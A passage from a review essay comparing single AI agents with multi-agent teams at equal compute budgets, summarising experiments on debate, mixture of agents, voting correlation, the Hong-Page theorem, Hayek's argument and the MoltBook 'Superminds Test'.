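| 500 | 0.390 | 0.380 | 0.365 |
| 1,000 | 0.418 | 0.388 | 0.381 |
| 2,000 | 0.421 | 0.403 | 0.398 |
| 5,000 | 0.427 | 0.420 | 0.417 |
| 10,000 | 0.426 | 0.420 | 0.423 |

These are average accuracies over all four models and both collections. The teams' lead at 100 tokens means little, because neither kind of system can reason usefully in so few. The single agent leads from 500 tokens, but by at most 3 percentage points, and its lead has almost disappeared by 10,000. On MuSiQue, the harder collection, however, debate between agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model, beat the ordinary single agent at every limit from 500 tokens upwards. At 5,000 tokens, debate scored 0.470 and the ordinary single agent 0.419. A single agent that first had to list and compare interpretations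 of the question scored 0.455.

The systems had the same token limit but did not use equal amounts of it. With 1,000 tokens allowed on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced roughly 200 to 300 tokens of visible reasoning when it ran as a single agent. It produced about twice that when it ran as a sequential team, in which a planner divides the question into steps and each worker passes its result to the next. The single agent still did better. It succeeded on 124 questions that the team failed, while the team succeeded on 72 that the single agent failed. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which sometimes led it to an answer that the single agent never reached. More often, it strayed from the question. On 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, the right answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final reply.

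To test the exception for imperfect use of context, Tran and Kiela damaged the text that Qwen3-30B received. The single agent led when they replaced 30 percent of the tokens with random ones, but the sequential team clearly led at 70 percent. Replacing tokens with a mask symbol had a similar effect. Deleting tokens or adding irrelevant sentences did not produce a lasting lead for the team. These results support the theory, although few real documents are 70 percent noise.

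When one agent could read all the evidence, dividing it among a team can make the answer much less accurate and use far more tokens. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, choose among four candidates. Every copy saw the facts that favoured a wrong candidate, but each saw only some of the facts that favoured the right one. After debating, the copies chose the right candidate 18.2 percent of the time, which was better than voting without discussion but worse than the 25 percent expected from random guessing. All the private facts came up in only 6 percent of the debates. One copy with all the facts in its prompt was right 92.5 percent of the time and used 777 tokens, compared with 23,604 for the debate.

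### Strengthening one agent or adding more

A computing budget can be used to make one agent stronger or to run more agents. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) models this choice mathematically for questions with two possible answers. It measures an agent's performance by its bias, μ, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for an agent that is always right. An agent with 60 percent accuracy has a bias of 0.2. If one weak agent receives x units of computation, its bias is about k × x^β, where k is a constant and the exponent β measures how quickly the bias grows with computation.

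The team is a tree. Groups of b agents vote, each group sends its result up to another group of b, and so on until one answer remains. Each level multiplies a small bias by

α = γ × [ρ + (1 − ρ) × v]

In this formula, v is the gain from a vote among b independent agents, which is 1.5 for three agents and 1.875 for five. γ is the reliability of messages, which is 1 if they always arrive intact and approaches 0 as they become noise. ρ is the correlation between the agents' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and approaches 1 if they all err together. Copies of the same base model tend to share errors, which raises ρ.

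If α is greater than 1, each level amplifies the bias until it reaches a ceiling. If α is 1 or less, the bias shrinks at each level, and a deep tree ends up no better than a coin toss. Liu and colleagues call this sudden change a phase transition. In their simulation, with groups of five and a message reliability of 0.6, independent agents give α = 1.125, so the bias grows. Once the correlation between agents exceeds about 0.24, the bias shrinks instead, and adding agents makes the result worse.

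Even a tree that amplifies can be a poor use of the budget. The bias of a team of N agents grows roughly as N^s, where s = log α / log b, and adding agents pays better than strengthening one only if

s > β

Groups of five with perfect messages and independent errors have an s of about 0.39, so doubling the number of agents raises a small bias by about 31 percent. The team therefore improves faster than a single agent whose bias rises by 20 percent when its computation doubles, but more slowly than one whose bias rises by 40 percent. Liu and colleagues also prove that s cannot exceed 1/2 for such trees, whatever the group size, so this kind of team cannot improve faster than a single agent when β is 1/2 or more. Even when s is larger than β, the team needs a budget large enough to cover the computation its messages use.

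A tree has an advantage over one central reader only because context is limited. If an agent can read 100,000 tokens at once and each report takes 1,000, it can use at most 100 reports, however large the total budget. In a tree, no agent reads more than b reports. With unlimited context, a central agent that read everything could do at least as well as any tree, by the same reasoning as the data processing argument.

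The model's teams are much simpler than real ones, because the agents only vote and don't divide the work or check one another's reasoning. The simulations that confirmed the threshold used the model's own assumptions. Liu and colleagues note that large experiments with real agents have met the same three obstacles, but they did not estimate β, γ and ρ for any real team. The model is therefore better evidence for which quantities to measure than for how many agents to use.

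### Coordination overhead and the shape of the task

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the widest experiment on real agents. The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All six tests required an agent to act, observe the result and act again. The researchers compared a single agent with four team designs. In an independent team, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their outputs without a vote. In a centralised team, one agent assigned and checked the work. A decentralised team debated, and a hybrid team combined debate with central control. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was no longer available for two of the tests, which left 260 combinations of model, design and test.

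| Test | One agent | Best team design | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 0.349 | 0.631, centralised | +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information online) | 0.318 | 0.347, decentralised | +9% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 0.629 | 0.664, decentralised | +6% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 0.344 | 0.350, independent | +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 0.522 | 0.511, hybrid | −2% |
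| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 0.568 | 0.346, hybrid | −39% |

The change averaged −0.3 percent across all team designs and tests, but almost none of the individual results were close to that average. The worst was a 70 percent drop for independent agents on PlanCraft.

The transcripts explain much of the contrast. To build a diorite wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the diorite into place and crafts the wall. The centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all of them could already see, and only the third agent did necessary work. On Finance Agent, one team member could study regulatory news while others read company filings or assessed the effects on operations. A single agent did these tasks in turn and explored each less thoroughly. Kim and colleagues rated the two tests as almost equally complex,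 so complexity alone does not account for the difference. The financial questions could be divided among agents, whereas each step in PlanCraft depended on the one before.

Dividing work among agents also adds turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response. Kim and colleagues found that a single agent took 7.2 turns on average and a hybrid team took 44.3, which is 515 percent more. This coordination overhead was 58 percent for independent teams, 263 percent for decentralised teams and 285 percent for centralised teams. If each system has about 4,800 reasoning tokens in total, a single agent can use roughly 670 per turn and a hybrid team only about 110. Turns also grew faster than the number of agents, and extrapolating the trend to ten agents gives about 157 turns. Kim and colleagues conclude that a fixed budget is spread too thin beyond three or four agents. This limit does not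 always hold, because Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents in a separate test of up to nine.

The budgets in this experiment may not have been equal. Kim and colleagues say in one place that they matched the maximum number of iterations and in another that they matched total reasoning tokens. Yet their figures for successes per thousand tokens imply that hybrid teams used nearly five times as many tokens as single agents for about the same success rate. If teams did use more tokens, their losses on PlanCraft are stronger evidence against them, and some of their gain on Finance Agent may have come from the extra computation.

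Kim and colleagues also found that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 percent of tasks. This threshold is best treated as a tendency, because their own results include exceptions. A decentralised team gained slightly on Workbench, where the single agent already scored 0.629, while a centralised team lost 19 percent on Terminal-Bench, where the single agent scored only 0.344. The statistical support also weakens once the analysis accounts for all 260 configurations coming from only six tests.

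A simple model by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows how such a tendency could arise. Suppose that in each round of debate, an agent with a wrong answer has a 20 percent chance of correcting it, and an agent with a right answer has a 10 percent chance of abandoning it. Accuracy then moves towards 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1), or about 67 percent, wherever it starts. A team that starts at 50 percent rises to 55 percent after one round, while a team that starts at 80 percent falls to 76 percent because it has more right answers to lose.

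Losses of this kind should be smaller when an external checker can verify the team's work. In *WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026), agents write programs along with proofs that the programs are correct, and Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, checks the proofs. The team splits a proof into smaller claims and assigns an agent to each. An agent that concludes its claim cannot be proved requests a change to the program. The other agents' finished proofs can carry over to the new version, so one agent's failure need not erase the rest of the work.

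This shared state affected how well the team used a larger budget. On a set of problems called Clever, Gloeckle and colleagues compared one long run by GPT-5 with two separate, shorter runs. After only 22 model calls, an agent working alone gained more from starting afresh than from continuing, while the team gained more from continuing until about 1,200 calls. A team using Claude Opus 4.5 also verified Heapsort, a standard but difficult sorting program, with 357 subagents, after the researchers themselves had divided the program into three parts.

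Although the team could keep improving, single agents solved more of the Verina problems with three of the four leading models. With Claude Opus 4.5, single agents solved 74.1 percent and the team solved 66.7 percent. The team was ahead only with Gemini 3 Pro, by 57.7 to 55.6 percent. Yet the team had twice the nominal allowance, since it could launch 128 agents for 8 turns each, or 1,024 turns, while the single agents had up to 16 attempts of 32 turns each, or 512. Sharing state seems to help a long run keep improving for longer, which matters most on problems too large for a short run.

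### Debate and mixture of agents on MMLU-Pro

The clearest result in favour of teams comes from *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026), which tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects. One of the team designs was a mixture of agents, in which several instances of the model write answers, one or more further layers of instances read the previous layer's answers and write improved versions, and a final instance combines the results. The budget was an estimate of running time that included both the arithmetic and the transfer of the model's values from memory.

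A single answer with step-by-step reasoning was right 64.3 percent of the time. With up to about 20 times the computing budget, self-consistency reached 68.7 percent, debate 70.0 percent and mixture of agents 71.4 percent. Self-consistency stopped improving at around ten answers, so a larger budget would probably not have closed the gap. Debate levelled off at about four agents, while mixture of agents kept improving up to the largest team tested, which had five models and four layers. Wunderlich and colleagues suggest that debate does worse because its agents carry all the earlier exchanges in their context. Each new layer in a mixture of agents reads only the layer before it.

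Extra computation helped most on difficult questions. Averaged over all the methods, the largest budgets raised accuracy from 8.4 to 17.4 percent on questions that the model rarely solved, but only from 94.4 to 96.6 percent on easy ones. But a single instance that criticised and rewrote its own answer did worse than one that answered only once, despite using more computation.

The advantage over self-consistency is small. Debate led by 1.3 points and mixture of agents by 2.7, but with 1,000 questions, an accuracy near 70 percent has a margin of error of almost 3 points. Wunderlich and colleagues also compared the best results among many configurations, which tends to favor methods with more settings to try. The gain may be real, but both points are reasons to test it again.

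Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment compared teams of agents with self-consistency at an equal number of tokens, counting both those the agents read and those they wrote. It used Llama 3.1 8B on 250 MMLU-Pro questions. Mixture of agents scored 7.2 points lower than self-consistency (confidence interval 2.8 to 11.8 points lower), the opposite of the earlier result. Debate scored 1.5 points lower, which is compatible with no difference. By the end, the debaters all agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4 percent of questions, compared with 2.4 percent for five separate answers.

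The smaller model probably doesn't fully explain the different results, since Wunderlich and colleagues saw an advantage for teams with the 8B model too. How each study measured its budget may matter more. Models usually read text much faster than they write it, and team members read a lot, so their reading uses up a larger share of a token budget than of a time budget. Another possible explanation is that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested one design, a two-layer mixture of agents, whereas Wunderlich and colleagues could choose the best of many. No experiment has yet separated these explanations by running the same teams under both budgets.

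### What an equal budget leaves out

Two systems can have equal budgets at one stage and unequal budgets at another. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of a planner, an executor and a critic on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks such as heating an object and putting it in the right place. Every role used the same unchanged model, Qwen2.5-7B. A program repeatedly revised the agents' prompts and kept the revisions that did not lower their scores. The single agent and the team had the same number of model calls for this search.

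On 134 new tasks, the single agent succeeded on 101 (75.4 percent) and the team on 103 (76.9 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.80). The budgets were equal only while the program was improving the prompts. During the test, the team used 32.2 calls per task and the single agent used 18.0. In another version of the experiment, the team had two to three times as many calls for improving the prompts, and both systems scored 73.9 percent.

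The program found no useful instructions for the planner or the critic and left both prompts empty. This may be because the team had to divide its search budget among three roles, or because a small model cannot plan or criticise better than it acts. With only 134 tasks and one run of each system, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from the team. But a buyer choosing between the two systems would have no reason to pay 80 percent more for the team.

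The experiments held quite different quantities equal.

| Experiment | Held equal | Could still differ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Kiela | Limit on thinking tokens | Thinking tokens actually used; reading | One agent slightly ahead from 500 tokens |
| Kim and colleagues | Iterations or reasoning tokens | Possibly total tokens | Depends on the task |
| Wunderlich and colleagues | Estimated running time, roughly | Exact cost of each method | Mixture of agents ahead |
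| Dylan and colleagues | Calls while improving the prompts | Calls during the test | No clear difference |
| Sajjadi Mohammadabadi | Tokens read and written | Running time | Self-consistency level with debate, ahead of mixture of agents |
| Gloeckle and colleagues | Nothing exactly | Number of turns | One agent ahead with three of four models |

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also combined 516 team configurations from nine published studies, including those of Tran and Kiela, Kim and colleagues, and Wunderlich and colleagues. In 123 cases, a team beat a single quick answer and could also be compared with a method that combined several answers. In 53 of those cases, the team did not beat the combined method. On average, teams scored 5.1 points lower than such methods, but only 1.2 points lower than single agents with a matched limit on some resource.

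The second figure is closer to the question of equal budgets, and it is almost a tie. It rests on two studies, Tran and Kiela's and Kim and colleagues', and uses only a small part of the latter. Leaving out Tran and Kiela's sequential team, which works much like one agent thinking in stages, changes their study's average from slightly negative to slightly positive. The nine studies are also not a random sample. Six set out to check claims about teams sceptically, and one paper supplied 180 of the 516 configurations. The synthesis gives good reason to distrust comparisons of teams with a single quick answer, but it cannot establish that one agent is generally better.

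The results conflict less once we account for the task and the context. When each step depends on the last, as in PlanCraft, a team uses computation on messages it hardly needs. When the work divides naturally, as in financial research, or the context is too damaged for one agent to use, a team can gain enough to make up for that extra computation. On ordinary questions that fit easily into one context, neither a single agent nor a team has a large advantage, and the choice of budget can determine which does better.

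### Small teams and older models

Most of these teams had between three and five members, and Kim and colleagues tested at most nine. The Heapsort run used hundreds of subagents, but it had a proof checker to catch every false step, and it wasn't directly compared with a single agent on the same program. The extrapolation to 157 turns for ten agents assumes that every team will communicate as these did. Large organisations keep communication manageable by not having everyone talk to everyone else. A well-designed team of a thousand agents might do the same, but these experiments can't show whether that would work.

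Nearly all the models date from 2025 or earlier, and some were small even then. Better models could change the comparison in either direction. If they use long contexts more reliably, one reason for using a team becomes weaker. The 45 percent tendency also suggests that teams will lose their advantage on any given test as single agents improve. But people will give better models harder work, on which a single agent may again fail most of the time, and some of it will not fit into one context. Better models may also delegate and summarise better. Kim and colleagues gave all the models identical prompts, so their results may underestimate teams whose designers adapt the instructions to each model.

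Comparing one agent with a team on an equal compute budget also leaves out how long the work takes. Ten agents that each do a tenth of a job may use more computation in total than one agent and still finish much sooner. The extra computation may be worthwhile for a laboratory racing a rival or a hospital that needs an answer today.

The agents in these experiments communicated almost entirely in written language, which is slow and loses detail. Kim and colleagues suggest that agents might instead share their internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Copies of one base model would be well suited to this because they already represent information in the same way, though they would still tend to make the same mistakes. If agents could share activations reliably and with little compute, γ in the phase transition model would rise and coordination would use less of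 the computing budget.

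## Can a society of AI systems be more intelligent than its best member?

Even if a team gains little over one agent with the same compute budget, a larger team with more compute might solve problems that none of its members could solve alone. Evans and colleagues expect the next great increase in intelligence to come this way. Their March 2026 essay argues that earlier "intelligence explosions" came from new social units rather than better individual brains. They say primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups rather than the difficulty of the habitat. Language then let each generation build on earlier knowledge without having to rediscover it, and writing, law and bureaucracy stored that knowledge in institutions. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy. Language models learn from the written record of this exchange, so Evans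 and colleagues see them as the next step in the same sequence.

Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports the economist Glen Weyl's view that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, because corporations, democracies and religions can do things that no person can do alone. Weyl uses the word much more loosely than Bostrom, whose definition excludes every human group that exists today.

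The history supports the forecast less than it seems to. Biologists dispute the claim about primates. In 2017, DeCasien, Williams and Higham compared more than 140 species and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did. Institutions were also the main way for humans to get past the limits of one person, because nobody could enlarge a brain or copy what it had learned. Developers can enlarge and copy a model, so they may not need a society for the reasons humans did.

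### Several voices in one chain of thought

The essay's most direct evidence comes from inside single models. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and they learn to do this when developers reward them for correct answers. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which Evans and Agüera y Arcas co-wrote, examines these chains of thought for signs of conversation.

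The researchers gave 8,262 problems, mostly in logic, mathematics and science, to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models without reasoning training. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to count four behaviours in the output: asking and answering a question, shifting perspective, setting perspectives against each other, and reconciling them. After adjustment for length, DeepSeek-R1's output was 34.5 percentage points more likely to contain questions and answers than that of DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base, and 21.3 points more likely to contain shifts of perspective. The differences between QwQ-32B and its ordinary counterpart were larger. In one chemistry problem, Gemini identified five "perspectives", including a sceptical checker and one that recalled similar reactions. To test whether Gemini could tell voices apart, the researchers removed the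 speakers' names from transcripts of human debates. Gemini matched the words to the right speaker 82 percent of the time with two speakers and 69 percent with four.

A second experiment changed the amount of conversation directly. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into thousands of patterns called features. They chose a feature that is active on words like "Oh!" when someone expresses surprise in conversation, and amplified it in an 8-billion-parameter model playing Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy on 1,024 puzzles rose from 27.1 to 54.8 percent. Suppressing the feature reduced it to 23.8 percent.

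Kim, Lai and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, rewarding only correct answers and correct formatting. Questions and conflicts between perspectives became more common anyway. In another comparison, they gave models examples to imitate before this training. After 40 steps, a model that had seen dialogues solved about 38 percent of the puzzles, while one that had seen correct solutions in a single voice solved 28 percent. With a different base model, the figures after 150 steps were 40 and 18 percent.

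This is good evidence that arguing with oneself can help, at least for small models on number puzzles, but it is less clear why. Amplifying the surprise feature also made the model check its results and abandon failed approaches more often, so conversation may help mainly because it prompts error-checking. Evans and colleagues write that the conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of reasoning models on hard problems, but the causal experiments used much smaller models than DeepSeek-R1, and the evidence for the large ones is statistical.

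The voices also share the same trained values and context, so none can have information that the others lack. Kim, Lai and colleagues deliberately leave open whether the text is a discussion within a simulated group or one mind's simulation of a discussion. If it is the second, the finding may favour a single system, which could get some of the benefits of a society on its own.

### Division of labour

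A real society can divide its work. Genewein and colleagues treat this as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. Agents might form automated corporations with their own goals and plans, or trade with one another in markets. Specialisation could also reinforce itself, because the resources it saves can support more members, who can specialise further. They give the example of Einstein, who could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food.

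*Distributional AGI Safety* describes the patchwork AGI hypothesis, in which general ability first appears in a network of narrower agents. In its example, a network produces a financial report. One agent coordinates the work, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse trends. Together they can produce a report that none of them could produce alone. Under the hypothesis, the best model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough, and a market of specialists develops without anyone planning it. A better coordinating program could then suddenly make the whole network much more capable.

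There might be no clear moment when such a network becomes generally intelligent. *Distributional AGI Safety* suggests watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems, across many fields, that no member can solve alone. Nobody has yet observed this across as many fields as the hypothesis requires. The case for a patchwork also depends partly on gaps in each model's abilities, which are narrowing. The paper, published in December 2025, said most models were limited to software tasks of under three hours. Agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

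People specialise because learning a profession takes years and nobody has time to learn them all. An AI model already has most of the skills its developers could give it, and a million copies have the same ones. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that specialisation among today's agents is often superficial, because it consists of prompting a general model to act as a reviewer or a planner. They think the gains often come from working in parallel instead. In the financial example, the agents under the coordinator differ mainly in their tools, and one agent with all three tools might be enough. The division of labour would last longer if the members had different training, or if each had access to data that its owner would not share.

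Genewein and colleagues also suggest that a collective could surpass human level even if its members could not. Single models might stall at human level because they learn human concepts and cannot form new ones. A million such models would work faster than one, but if they all lack the same concept, it is hard to see how adding more models would supply it.

### Condorcet's jury theorem and shared errors

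Members with identical skills can still help one another if they make different mistakes. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave the classic argument in 1785. Suppose that three people vote on a question with two possible answers, and each is right with probability p. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

P = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three voters are each right with probability p = 0.6, independently of one another, their majority is right with probability 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648. A majority of 101 such voters would be right about 98 percent of the time, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows. When p is below 0.5, adding voters makes the majority less reliable. If p is 0.4, a majority of three is right only 35.2 percent of the time, and larger groups do worse.

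*Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the assumptions: the voters are equally competent, are right more often than wrong, vote independently, and each choose between two options. Independence is the hardest to satisfy with AI systems. Voting among copies of a model removes random errors but not the mistakes the model makes consistently. Suppose a model is right 60 percent of the time. If it has a 60 percent chance of being right on every question, many copies voting together would almost always be right. If it always gets the same 60 percent of questions right and the rest wrong, a million copies would still score 60 percent.

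Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, express the loss as an effective number of voters. If N voters have errors with correlation ρ, they are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent voters, which can never exceed 1/ρ. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges from seven model families turned out to be worth about two. By this formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44, and no panel with the same correlation could be worth more than about 2.3 independent judges, whatever its size. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), which draws on the votes of 28 models, reaches a similar conclusion: when errors are positively correlated, some error remains however large the committee becomes.

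Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 13 small models in teams of up to 30 copies. On school mathematics problems, a single agent was right 34.3 percent of the time. At least one of 30 copies was right on 54.4 percent of the problems, but voting was barely more accurate than a single agent. Letting the agents read one another's answers and revise their own raised accuracy by 26.5 points with one partner and 26.6 points with 29. Much of that gain probably had little to do with seeing other agents' answers, because the prompts had asked for an answer before any reasoning, and revision gave most models their first chance to reason. Teams of different models beat their best member at rough numerical estimates, such as how much of something a country uses in a year, but not on questions with a right or wrong answer.

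A majority vote among models from different developers can be less accurate than the best model if the models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The best model scored 90.5 percent and the majority vote 84.3 percent, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average.

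A majority vote can still beat its best voter if the voters are about equally good and see different evidence. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), three versions of one model classified speakers at city council meetings. Each version received different examples or a different stretch of the recording. They scored 84.7, 85.2 and 86.7 percent separately and 87.7 percent by majority vote. The vote beat the best version by only one percentage point, but all three versions used the same base model, so different inputs can partly make up for identical training.

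### Does diversity beat ability?

In 2004, the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page published a stronger claim, that under certain conditions a team of randomly chosen problem solvers outperforms a team of the best ones. In their model, one solver improves a proposed solution until it gets stuck, then the next solver continues from there. The team stops when no member can improve the result. Every solver sometimes gets stuck on an imperfect solution when working alone, but for every imperfect solution, at least one type of solver can improve it.

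In a very large pool of solvers, each type appears many times. The top performers will all be copies of the best type, so they get stuck in the same places. A large enough random team will include every type, so some member can improve on any solution short of the best, and the team eventually reaches the best one.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that this proof does little more than restate its assumptions. The winning team is assumed to contain someone who can fix any mistake, while the losing team consists of copies of one solver. She also found an error in the original statement of the theorem. She argued that Hong and Page's supporting computer simulation showed that randomness is useful in algorithms, which was already well known, and showed nothing about diverse groups of people. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) also calls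 the conclusion "a trivial product of its constructed premises". It gives the two groups different properties and proves an opposite theorem, that ability trumps diversity.

Thompson's objection is very damaging when the theorem is applied to human teams, because nobody recruits ten copies of one expert. But a company can run ten copies of its best model, and the theorem is a fair, if rather obvious, warning about such a team. It doesn't show that a mixed team would do better, because that depends on whether its members can correct one another.

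The Colombian law test nearly satisfied the assumption about diversity, since for almost every question at least one model had the right answer. The vote failed because the test didn't satisfy another assumption in Hong and Page's model, that all the solvers agree on what counts as an improvement and can recognise one. This assumption is realistic in mathematics with a proof checker, but in the law test the models that were wrong had no reliable way to identify the dissenter's answer as correct.

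### Hayek's argument and the speed of copies

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek argued for decentralised decisions because the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people. Much of it concerns local and temporary circumstances, such as an idle machine or a half-empty ship, and is out of date before a central planner can collect it. He concluded that the people on the spot should decide, using prices to learn what they need to know about everyone else. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economise, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin. This argument does not require the members of a society to find the best answer to a common question.

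Copies of one AI can exchange knowledge in ways that people cannot. Genewein and colleagues point out that the copies can store and replay one another's experiences. They can also share the adjustments that learning makes to a network, so what one instance learns in a warehouse could change all the others. Hayek's planner had to work from statistics that left out most local detail, but a central AI with an instance in every workplace could receive that detail directly, perhaps within seconds.

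This reply answers Hayek's point about slow communication. It works less well for knowledge that starts with people or rival firms, who may have reasons to withhold it. A buyer who would pay 100 for a machine has no reason to tell the seller so, however fast the connection. A central system also has to work out which of its billions of reports matter. Weyl makes a similar point about Kaizen, the Japanese approach to improving factories. Nobody could teach every worker everything about making a car, so managers had to guess which information would be most useful to each. More powerful AI could guess better, but it would also have to understand a world that contains more powerful AI.

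Genewein and colleagues add that an agent may not be able to learn to act well just by watching a recording of another agent's actions. Also, the more that copies share what they learn, the more alike they become, and the less likely one is to notice another's mistake. High bandwidth between copies weakens Hayek's argument for separate decision-makers, but it also makes it harder to achieve the independence that Condorcet's theorem requires.

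Hayek's argument and the reply to it are largely about who controls the agents. If the reply is right, one owner could coordinate a vast number of instances without a market.

### The Superminds Test on MoltBook

Li and colleagues used MoltBook, a social network on which more than two million AI agents post and comment, to test whether collective intelligence appears without anyone organising it. They added their own "probing agents", disguised as ordinary members, which posted problems and left the others to respond as they liked. The experiment, called the Superminds Test, had three tiers, each testing an ability that the tier above requires.

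| Tier | Task | Posts | Posts that ordinary agents ignored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint reasoning | Answer an expert-level exam question | 2,158 | 98.4% | A correct comment on 4 posts |
| Information synthesis | Solve a school arithmetic problem from facts in several comments | 103 | 90.3% | 11 of 17 comments correct |
| Basic interaction | Continue a sequence of numbers | 50 | 70% | 6 of 17 comments correct |

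The questions in the top tier came from Humanity's Last Exam, which was very difficult for the models of the time. Working alone, GPT-5.2 answered 7.0 percent correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7 percent. On MoltBook, 0.19 percent of the posts received at least one correct comment. A judge model read each discussion as a whole and rated only 0.14 percent as having reached the right answer.

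Almost all of this gap arose because so few questions received comments. On the 35 that did, the results were much closer. Alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered seven correctly and GPT-5.2 answered five. Four discussions contained a correct comment, and three reached the right answer overall. So the agents did no better together than separately, but 35 questions are too few to measure the difference well.

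To check whether the discussions contained useful hints, Li and colleagues also gave nine models the comments that didn't state an answer. Three models improved, one stayed the same and five got worse, with changes ranging from a gain of 8.6 percentage points to a loss of 11.4. These changes may be mostly noise. GPT-5.2 answered five of the 35 questions correctly in one run without comments and three in another, a difference as large as its improvement with comments. Only 3.6 percent of the comments contained correct reasoning, and 76.5 percent were superficial or irrelevant, including many that simply praised the question.

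In the second tier, agents could combine one another's information when they tried, but they ignored nine posts out of ten. A post might ask for a basketball player's total score over four years, while comments from other probing agents gave the number of games she played each year and her points per game. Of the 17 comments from ordinary agents, 12 attempted the problem and 11 were right.

In the lowest tier, an agent only had to read the latest number and post the next one. Of the 17 replies, ten were off-topic or spam and one had the wrong format. Even popular posts elsewhere on the platform rarely led to more than one round of replies, so the lack of interest in the test posts was not unique to the experiment.

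Li and colleagues conclude that scale alone does not produce collective intelligence, and that sparse, shallow interaction is the main obstacle. The first conclusion is sound, but the Superminds Test is weaker evidence about what a society of agents could do, because nothing on MoltBook rewarded an agent for solving a stranger's exam question. Two million people on a general social network might ignore most of these posts too. A patchwork AGI would presumably pay its members or assign them work, and the test did neither.

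### From a crowd to a society

A team whose agents pay attention to one another can still fail to use its best member's knowledge. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four different models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, discuss exam questions for four rounds and then vote. They used 100 questions from each of five collections.

| Collection | Best single model | Team | Team told which member was the expert |
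|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 86.5% | 86% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78% | 76% | 83% |
| SimpleQA | 52% | 51% | 60% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29% | 28% | 36% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% |

The teams scored below their best member on all five collections, although only the gap on MATH-500 is large enough to be meaningful. The teams beat the best single model on four of the five when the researchers told them which member was strongest on each question. Even then, they scored below a hypothetical team that answers correctly whenever at least one member does. The paper's headline losses of 6.3 to 41.1 percent are measured against this hypothetical team.

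Knowing the expert helped much less in another experiment, which used the older and smaller models Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Teams ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon, and one member received NASA's reasoning about every item. The teams' rankings had 78.7 percent more error than the expert's own when the teams weren't told who the expert was, and 81.8 percent more when they were. The transcripts show that this happened because agents compromised with the expert instead of deferring. When the expert explained that a heating unit was of little use, for example, another agent moved it up the list as a compromise. Larger teams made even less use of the expert's knowledge. Human groups usually match their expert once they know who it is, according to the research that Pappu and colleagues cite.

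An advantage of the habit of compromise was that the team's result hardly suffered when one member was instructed to sabotage the ranking. A team that always deferred to its supposed expert would do better if the expert were real but much worse if it were an impostor, so how the members decide whom to believe is very important.

A society of AI systems can be more intelligent than its best member when its members respond to one another's work, some know or try things that others would miss, and the group can recognise a better contribution. A proof checker or a laboratory experiment can identify that contribution even if nobody knows in advance which member is right, but a vote can do so only where most members already tend to be right. The benefit also has to outweigh the resources the group uses to communicate, so societies are best suited to tasks that divide naturally into parts.

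One owner could meet all of these conditions by training its models differently and giving them different tools and information. Rival owners have stronger reasons to develop different systems, but those systems may still make the same errors. The nine judges that amounted to two independent votes came from seven model families.

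## Why might one decision-maker at the top be better?

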